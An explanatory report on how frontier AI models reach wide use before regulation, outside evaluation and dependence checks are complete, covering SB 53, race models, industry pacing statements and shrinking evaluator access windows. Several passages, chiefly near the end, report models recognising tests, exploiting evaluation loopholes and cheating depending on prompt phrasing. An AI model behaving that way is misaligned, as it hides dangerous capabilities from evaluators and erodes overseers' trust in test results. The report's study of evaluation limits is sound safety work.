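# Deploying frontier AI before regulation, independent evaluation and knowledge of dependence are in place

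## What governance gates are and how early deployment reorders them

A governance gate is a check that an artificial intelligence (AI) model should pass before it moves to wider use. The gate may be the developer's own testing, an evaluation by outside experts, or a legal requirement. An institution that buys access, such as a hospital or ministry, may also set one by asking what it would do if it later had to stop using the model. Companies that develop advanced AI often put a new model into use before every check is finished.

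The order matters because people decide differently about a product once others rely on it. Before release, an executive or regulator decides whether to allow the product, but after release they have to decide whether to withdraw it, weighing its flaws against the losses to everyone who has built work around it.

### Frontier models and deployment

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that handles many kinds of task, from writing code to answering medical questions. Its capability is at or near the highest available at its date. Because capability keeps rising, a model at the frontier can be well behind it a year later.

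California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines frontier models by computing power, which is easier to measure. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is one trained using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold. A developer can calculate its computing total in advance, but the total is only a proxy for what the model can do. Capability is closer to the source of the risk, but nobody can apply that definition without first testing the model. California's legislators seem to have expected their threshold to become outdated, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, with the first review due by 1 January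 2027.

Deployment means putting a model to practical use, whether inside its developer, with selected partners or with the public. Internal deployment is practical use by the developer's staff and systems, before or without a public release. Some laws define the word more narrowly. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, although a separate provision calls for large developers to assess the risks of internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and concludes that in most of them "deploy" can be read more broadly than public or commercial release. This gives only weak assurance that the texts cover internal deployment, since a company's lawyers may prefer the narrower reading.

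Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, say that a system moves from development to internal deployment when it performs tasks and produces value for the organisation that built it. They also explain that the version staff use can carry more risk than the public version, because developers often run "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or start training runs. So a model's practical use, or its riskiest use, may begin before its public release.

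### Four kinds of gate

Developers themselves run the gate closest to the model. Many publish a safety framework, a policy that ties capability thresholds to required safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. It also describes several companies that added safeguards to new models that year after their own pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

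Independent evaluation means that people the developer does not employ test a model or its safeguards. A developer might give a pre-release copy to the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and wait for its findings before setting a launch date. The access window is the time an evaluator has with the model before release.

Law or official review can also set a gate. SB 53 requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments for each new frontier model before or when deploying it. The act does not require official approval for the release.

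The remaining gate is a check for dependence by the institution that adopts the model. A user or institution is dependent on a system if it could not stop using it without serious loss or a long transition. Before adopting a model to draft discharge letters, a hospital could estimate the money, time and performance it would lose by moving to another system or to none, and have staff write the letters unaided for a week.

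Few of these parties can stop a release. An outside evaluator can usually only report, the Californian public only receives a document, and the hospital controls only its own purchase. Usually only the developer can stop a release, and it also has the most to gain from going ahead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes one attempt to constrain that choice, EU guidance that calls for companies to explain in a report on the model why they are proceeding with deployment. The company still decides, but it has to leave a record that others can criticise.

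### The textbook order and the accelerated order

A cautious institution would put the gates before general use. Early deployment puts general use first.

| Step | Textbook order | Accelerated order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer tests the model | General use begins |
| 2 | Outside evaluators examine it | Users and institutions come to depend on it |
| 3 | An authority gives permission | Evaluators examine it |
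| 4 | A limited group uses it | Legislators and regulators write rules |
| 5 | Adopters study their dependence | |
| 6 | General use begins | |

Both columns are simplified. Developers nearly always run some of their own tests before a release, so the accelerated order rarely occurs exactly as shown.

For most AI products, no law ever required the textbook order, although AI software that counts as a medical device is one exception. Bengio and colleagues found at the start of 2026 that most risk management for general-purpose AI was still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to make some practices legal requirements. A company that releases early therefore usually breaks no rule. The textbook order comes from other industries. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies in the United States submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing, and that nuclear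 plants have government inspectors on site.

OpenAI has roughly followed both orders at different times. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after outside researchers had studied it, and said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. On 30 November 2022 it opened ChatGPT free to anyone with an account in the countries it served. OpenAI had tested the system and trained it to refuse some requests, but it did not widen access in stages. The company called the launch a research preview and said it wanted users' feedback, an early form of the argument that developers learn things from public use that they cannot learn from tests. EU legislators were still negotiating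 the AI Act, and its obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, two years and eight months after the launch.

The comparison is slightly too favorable to GPT-2. OpenAI published that model as files anyone could copy, so it could not have recalled the model later, and staging the release was the only control it had. ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company could in principle have switched it off at any time since its release. The number of people who now use it makes that hard. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week.

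### Five ways of getting ahead of a gate

Use can overtake a check by several routes, and the routes call for different remedies.

- Shortening a gate leaves the check in place with less time or a narrower scope. An evaluator who planned three weeks of tests gets three days.
- Skipping a gate means that the check does not happen. This is often lawful. SB 53 makes a large developer summarise how far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments but sets no minimum, so "not at all" appears to be a permissible answer.
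- A developer can release before a gate takes effect. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and it applied from 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), so a model that came out in October 2025 needed no report under the act. Some laws widen this gap with a transition rule, which exempts products already on the market or gives them more time.
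- A developer can move use to a place the gate does not cover. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is an example: on Kwon and Casper's reading, its enforcement reaches only systems that a company releases externally. The same model at work inside the company would fall outside it, whatever its capabilities.
- Rewriting a gate changes the requirement before the model has to meet it. SB 53 allows a large developer to do this with its own safety framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

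A legal minimum for the access window would address shortened tests but not internal use, and a wider definition of deployment would cover internal use but still leave companies free to rewrite their frameworks. None of the five routes proves bad faith. If a model launches a month before a law applies, the developer may have chosen the launch date long before legislators chose the law's start date. A developer may also rewrite a threshold because the old one measured the wrong thing.

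### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why the order of use and checks matters comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know about the harms and be able to change the technology, and that they seldom have both at once. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as the book puts it in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

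In Collingridge's example, retold by Croy (1996) in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, engineers and governments in 1908 could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Later generations could see the damage but found the car very hard to change. This is partly for physical reasons, since developed technologies come to rely on one another and changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points to a political reason as well, which is that groups form around a technology and acquire an interest in its continuing. Economists call the resulting condition lock-in.

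Because Collingridge held that early prediction fails, he advised people to prefer decisions they can correct, where a mistake shows up quickly and costs little to undo. He called the cost of applying the remedy the "control cost", and where that cost is unknown he favoured options with low fixed costs. A hospital that estimates its switching cost before it signs a contract is following his advice. The accelerated order goes against this advice, because dependence raises the control cost before the evaluation that might reveal a mistake takes place.

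Croy's main objection is that the dilemma allows only for ignorance and late knowledge, when most technologies fall somewhere between them. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. Croy also objects to the remedy of keeping decisions easy to correct. Doing so costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some ability to predict the technology's effects. He adds that a less flexible course can be equally reasonable when time is short, for example in a race to be first in the market.

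The objection is a strong one for frontier AI. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 acted before release on test results that left a serious possibility open but did not prove it. Acting on such partial evidence depends on tests that work, however. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before deployment. They also describe a risk that Collingridge's formula leaves out, which is that a government that acts too early may entrench an ineffective rule.

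### The pacing problem

The legal counterpart is the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the institutions that make and apply law. Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) quotes Larry Downes, a writer on technology and business, as saying that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." Some products then fall under rules written for something else, or under no rules at all. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

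Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem are easily confused, but each can arise without the other. A legislature that could act overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma because it would not know what to prohibit. If a bill took three years to pass, the pacing problem would remain even for a legislature that knew every risk in advance.

Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, rejects the idea that law trails behind technology. She looked for the supposed sequence of new technology, legal failure and legal repair in the histories of the printing press, the camera, the computer, the internet and the drone, and found no common pattern. She also argues that law shapes what a technology becomes. Her clearest example is the OncoMouse, a mouse that scientists engineered to develop cancer. The United States granted a patent on it, and Canada's Supreme Court refused one. The two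 countries' patent statutes use almost identical language, so the difference came from the people interpreting them. The paper, a working draft, shows that a late rule can be the result of a decision, though not that legislatures are quick.

California's record supports Jones in part. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53 on the same subject, but the governor vetoed it. He signed SB 53 a year later, a delay due more to the veto than to any inability to write a law in time. The further three months before SB 53 took effect look more like the ordinary slowness that the pacing problem describes.

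## Why competing developers release early

A developer that releases a model before the checks are finished takes on some of the risk itself. A harmful model can drive away customers and bring lawsuits, and in the scenarios that most worry researchers, it would destroy the company and much else. Game theorists and economists have built several formal models of why a developer with rivals might accept that risk anyway. These describe how fast or how carefully companies develop AI but don't predict launch dates. They are still relevant to early release because a company that gains by arriving first also gains by shortening any step between finishing a model and releasing it.

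### One race with one winner

The usual starting point is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the losing teams' precautions don't reduce the risk.

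A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. Against that, it adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams settle where gain and cost are equal, which gives

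s = μ/(en), and a probability of disaster of 1 − μ/(en),

as long as μ is smaller than en. Above that value every team chooses complete safety. Adding teams raises the danger because each one was less likely to win in the first place, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

Knowledge of capabilities changes the result. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety by its lead Δ over the second team, at s = Δ/e, again up to 1. Putting μ = 2 and e = 1 into the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

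| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's take every precaution here. Once both capabilities are known, a team with a narrow lead cuts its precautions to keep it. But Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity between teams and μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, are both low. They also found that when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

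The model depends on the strong assumptions that one winner takes everything and that nobody can respond to a rival's actions. But several companies sell frontier models at the same time and watch one another closely.

### A race of many rounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a repeated game, in which rivals can respond to each other's earlier choices. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to large language models. Each player runs a company and chooses Safe or Unsafe development in every round, before seeing the rival's choice for that round. Safe earns 1.0 if the rival is also Safe and 0.6 if the rival is Unsafe. Unsafe earns 2.4 if the rival is Safe and 2.0 if the rival is also Unsafe. Unsafe therefore earns 1.4 more whatever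 the rival does, which game theorists call dominance. It also moves the company 1.5 steps forward, compared with 1 for Safe.

The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it stops after each round with a probability of one in five, so the average length is nine. The company that is further ahead at the end wins 100, and tied companies split the prize. Playing Unsafe has no downside until the race ends, when the winner, but not the loser, risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is a cap (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version) multiplied by the fraction of rounds the winner played Unsafe.

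For a race of exactly nine rounds, these rules give a company the following expected earnings:

| How the companies play | Cap 10% | Cap 60% | Cap 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe against an always-Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe once against an always-Safe rival | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the low cap, a company that always plays Unsafe earns more than it would if both companies stayed Safe. At the higher caps it earns less, because the risk accumulates. Mutual safety is still fragile because, as the bottom row shows, one Unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize at little risk if the rival does not respond. A rival that copies the last move catches up one round later, unless the race has already ended. In a simulation of competing strategies, Fernández Domingos and Han found that "always Unsafe" did best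 at the 10% cap, "start Unsafe, then copy" at 60% and "start Safe, then copy" at 90%.

In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Players were no more careful at the 90% cap than at the 60% cap, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices, contrary to the two predictions the experimenters had registered in advance. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, a player was more likely to choose Unsafe after the opponent had just done so. When the two players were level and had both been playing Safe, one Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8. Players who were behind also tended to take more risk, but this result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it was statistically significant only when the analysis also included each player's first move. Because every participant had a rival,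 the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

The seven language models varied far more than a simple account of racing would predict. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and the Gemini models between 73% and 83%. Pham and colleagues warn against treating these rates as strategies. They tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of play correctly only 22% of the time. Telling a model that its executive liked or disliked risk moved its Unsafe rate by 50 percentage points or more. It seems to me that the rates are evidence of how models respond to prompts, not of how companies behave.

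### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure, in months, how much competition speeds up development. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research into stronger models, devotes 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three. If none occurs, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

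Two forces push the labs to hurry. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, because the other two bear the rest. A head start also takes the prize away from rivals, although somebody wins it however fast the industry moves. Gan expresses the combined effect as a hurdle, meaning the cut in danger that a lab demands before it will accept one more month of delay:

racing hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

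With three labs (N = 3), a monthly discount rate of 0.25% (r), a contest sensitivity to arrival dates of 0.075 (κ) and a prize worth half the industry's value (π = 0.5), the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for every lab to maximise their joint value, the hurdle is r, or 0.25% a month. The racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe, whereas under the common rule it lasts 69 months and the probability is 6%.

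Only the second pair of numbers is a result. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and chose κ to match. The common rule is also extreme, since it cuts the research share from 50% to 0.06%.

The results depend heavily on the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8% with a research share of 0.72%, for which Gan's formula for arrival dates gives about 48 months. The contest for the prize then explains 44% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65%, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the forces. Below a probability of about 11.8%, no value of κ makes labs race as hard as the model assumes. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%, but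 these figures should be lower than the model's because they do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

Restraint by one lab helps only a little. If one of the three adopts the coordinated pace, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, but this reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. As in the 2013 model, the probability rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four.

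None of this concerns the checks on a finished model. The labs earn nothing from serving customers in Gan's calculation, and the common rule moves computing power from research to customers. An agreement on pace could therefore come with wider use of existing models.

### The cost of holding a release back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a law requiring it. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm moves beyond the level that safety knowledge has reached, in which case both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

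The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α measures how much a firm gains from its own capability and β how much it loses from its rival's. Below the lower threshold, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Above the upper one, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium, and always racing is not. Between the two, the firms may either keep to a safe pace or race. When they keep to a safe pace, each holds back because it expects the other to race if it races itself.

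That threat works only if the rival can detect cheating. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys the model, which is when its rival can see it. A firm that breaks the agreement goes undetected during the lag. If safety advances at half the maximum speed and the lag is six months, the cheating firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. At moderate levels of danger, the agreement holds only if the lag is below a critical length. The lag does not matter when the danger is so low that no agreement would hold, or so high that the agreement holds whatever the lag.

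Holding releases back may therefore have a drawback. If a company tests for three more months before launch, its rivals cannot see what it has built during that time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies disclose internal progress before deployment, for example through independent evaluators who work inside the company, so that they can keep testing without hiding their progress.

Their result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use the information only to decide how many precautions to drop. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to detect cheating.

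Fudenberg and Koh's lag model assumes that an AI model creates profit and danger only after deployment. But Kwon and Casper describe developers using unreleased models for their own work, with fewer restrictions than the public version has. In that case, a lag would delay when the rival sees the model without delaying the danger.

How much a developer loses by delaying a release also depends on which competitor it is worried about. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely, for example by training on the outputs of American models. If American labs held each model for six more months, Chinese labs would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from. On this view, a delay roughly preserves the American lead. It can therefore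 weaken an agreement between two American companies while doing little harm to their position against foreign competitors.

### Code red, funding and a stock listing

OpenAI's "code red" is the best-known case of a developer responding to a rival. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. In early December, according to The Wall Street Journal and The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo telling them to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model, but executives refused. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its date.

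The memo shows that competition changed what OpenAI's staff worked on. It is reasonable to infer from the Journal's account that competition also moved the launch date, but Simo denied it. The case is even weaker as evidence about safety, because employees reportedly wanted a better product, which does not show that OpenAI shortened a safety test. The same memo also delayed other products, so pressure from a rival can slow some releases while speeding up others.

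Pressure from investors is harder to document. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Investors who pay that price presumably expect fast growth, and new models are one way to deliver it. But this is an argument from incentives, and the size of a funding round does not show that any investor asked for an earlier launch.

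Anthropic's stock listing is a useful test because the company decided to slow down soon afterwards. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone by at least six weeks its pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He said no safety incident had caused the delay and the company wanted stronger safeguards first.

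Anthropic's postponement shows that public shareholders do not make restraint impossible, but it is a limited counterexample. The company already had the money, smaller-scale research continued, and it postponed training a future model rather than releasing a finished one. Nobody outside the company can know whether it would have made the same announcement two weeks before the listing.

There were also signs of a wider slowdown. In August, the technology columnist Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that the leading developers seemed almost to have paused, although they had no formal agreement. That would fit the cooperative outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Siegler also mentions a government plan to vet frontier models before wide release, so the companies may equally have been waiting to see what the White House would require.

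### The calls for a common pace

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. One copy lists 1,171 signatories, and Fudenberg and Koh cite a later count of 1,386. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a pause. One reason they gave was that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI.

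This is good evidence of what insiders believe about their industry, but not evidence that any particular model was released too early. It is also more about the race to automate AI research than about product launches.

In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for slowing development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). President Donald Trump rejected the idea of guardrails, saying that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026).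 The White House Accord that six companies signed at the end of September set no limit on the speed of development.

Zuckerberg's reply is a real challenge to the race models, since he is in effect saying that a company can hold back by itself when it has reason to. Gan would answer that it can, but that its rivals will slow down much less than it does. Other critics suspect the motives behind the calls. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Leading developers do stand to gain from rules that hold back challengers, but their account of competitive pressure could still be true and their worry genuine.

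By November the proposals had become more specific. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and not go past it until they can monitor their models well enough. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, he did not say what the first limit should be and conceded that perplexity does not directly measure how well a model does the tasks people care about. Methods that improve a model's reasoning can make it more capable without changing its perplexity.

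In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed something closer to Gan's common rule. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, an auditor would verify the figures, and a cap would limit the share used for capability research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. Gan's formula, from a different starting point, gives about seven months for the same cap. By either estimate, the cap is far milder than the rule that produced the 69-month figure.

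In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei argued that voluntary measures were not enough and set out principles for a federal law. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours with a proposal for flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These statements are consistent with the race models, in which developers do not keep a promise to slow down unless others are bound by it or can see whether it is kept. A company also gives up little by making such statements while no such law exists.

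### Reputation and liability

Developers may also benefit from caution. Amodei argued in his second essay that recruits, customers and the media reward companies for responsible practice (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz complains that the essay asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but the narrower point about rewards is plausible. Meta publicised its delay, which suggests that the company expected some credit for it. None of the race models above includes such a gain, so they probably overstate the pressure to hurry, though nobody has measured by how much.

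Liability works by making developers fear having to pay for harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had rushed its GPT-4o model to market ahead of a rival. The allegation is unproven, but it shows how a hurried release can become part of a legal case against the developer.

A perfect liability rule would have roughly the effect of making each lab count all the danger from its own research instead of a third of it. In Gan's model, with labs still competing for the prize, that change would cut the research share from 50% to 3.1% and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 33%. Real liability is weaker, because a company can pay no more than it owns, and after such a catastrophe there might be no company left to sue. Liability is better suited to smaller harms, where a claimant can identify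 the product and a court can order payment.

Careful testing improves a developer's reputation only if customers know about it. They can see a model's price and performance on the day it launches, but somebody has to tell them how much testing took place.

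## Shortened independent evaluation

Outside evaluators are among the few people who can tell customers how much testing a model has had. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which measures how well AI models carry out long tasks without human help. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on developers for early access to their models and free use of them. The developer usually decides how long that access lasts.

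### From contract to publication

An outside evaluation starts with a contract that sets out what to test, and the evaluator usually signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The developer then provides access, most often through an application programming interface (API), which lets the evaluator send prompts to a model on the developer's servers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call this black-box access, because the evaluator sees what the model writes but not the calculations behind it. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see how likely the model was to choose other words, and can train it further on chosen examples. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model's internal workings.

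The evaluator then builds a test setup. A language model only produces text, so the evaluator connects it to a program, called a scaffold, that lets it run code, open files and work through many steps. Somebody also has to write or adapt the tasks and fix their bugs.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails to plan a cyberattack may lack the skill, but it may also have refused or misunderstood the instructions. To find out which, evaluators try other prompts and tools, and sometimes ask for a version of the model without its safety training. They then analyse the results by reading records of what the model did, repeating tests that broke and estimating the uncertainty. Finally, the developer reviews the draft report for confidential information and the evaluator publishes it.

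A short access window mainly reduces the time for building tests and scaffolds, eliciting the model's abilities and analyzing results. With three weeks or less, according to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and try basic prompts, which is enough to find obvious problems. They usually have no time to design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat tests that failed. The main danger is a false negative, in which evaluators miss a dangerous ability. False positives also become more likely, because evaluators don't have time to check alarming results. Charnock and colleagues based these conclusions on published evaluations and earlier research. They did not compare a short and a long evaluation of the same model, so they cannot say how much a short window weakens an evaluation.

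### Access windows from GPT-4 to GPT-5

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine OpenAI's new model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. One tester said that OpenAI should have been growing more cautious as its models improved, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's evaluators had one week that year with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though a footnote says less than a week for Sonnet 4.5. METR had about four weeks with GPT-5.

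| Model | Time for testing | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About six months | Apparently all testers, inside and outside OpenAI |
| o3 (April 2025) | Days | Some testers |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | One week | Outside evaluators |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | About four weeks | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | One week or less | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute |

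The drop from six months to days is probably exaggerated, because the GPT-4 figure seems to cover the whole testing period, while the o3 figure covers the time individual testers were given. The later figures don't show a steady decline either. Less information is available for 2026. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI first offered in a limited preview, describes the kinds of access in detail but doesn't give the number of days.

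The usual yardstick is 20 business days (four weeks), set out in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Among the models in the table, only GPT-4 and GPT-5 reached that length. It is less clear how binding the figure is. Charnock and colleagues describe it in one sentence as appropriate for most evaluations and in another as required by the Code for most of them, and both descriptions leave room for exceptions. The separate duty to use outside evaluators is firmer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes an appendix that says signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

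OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The appeal to automation is reasonable for tests that consist of thousands of standard prompts, which a computer can run and score overnight, but it is weaker for designing a new test or judging a strange result. When the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*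 (2026).

Automation also doesn't address the Financial Times's other complaint, that OpenAI had not run some tests. OpenAI had promised to check whether extra training could make a model useful for misuse, such as developing biological weapons, but the newspaper found that it had done this only with older, less capable models.

### How many trials it takes to find a rare failure

Suppose a model fails dangerously once in every 10,000 uses, so that the probability of failure in one use is p = 0.0001. One trial passes without a failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

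1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 5,000 trials, the chance is 39%. With 20,000 trials, it is 86%.

To connect this with access windows, suppose also that an evaluator can run and check 1,000 trials per business day. Time spent on building the test setup then costs the short evaluation much more than the long one:

| Access window | Chance of a find, no setup time | Chance of a find, three days of setup |
|---|---|---|
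| 5 business days | 39% (5,000 trials) | 18% (2,000 trials) |
| 20 business days | 86% (20,000 trials) | 82% (17,000 trials) |

If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, a billion uses after release would produce about 100,000 failures. Given how many people use leading AI systems, a popular model could reach a billion uses within weeks. Even if 5,000 trials produce no failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean 600,000 failures in a billion uses.

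Real trials, however, are not independent, because evaluators tend to run the same task many times and repetitions of one task resemble each other. In the extreme case where one situation in 10,000 always triggers the failure and the others never do, an evaluator who runs 100 trials in each of 50 situations has a 0.5% chance of finding the failure, compared with 39% for 5,000 independent trials. METR believes that the prompts in its scaffold and the exact phrasing of its instructions can also change how often a model cheats.

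METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its failure rate will be lower in testing than in real use, and running more trials will do little to correct that.

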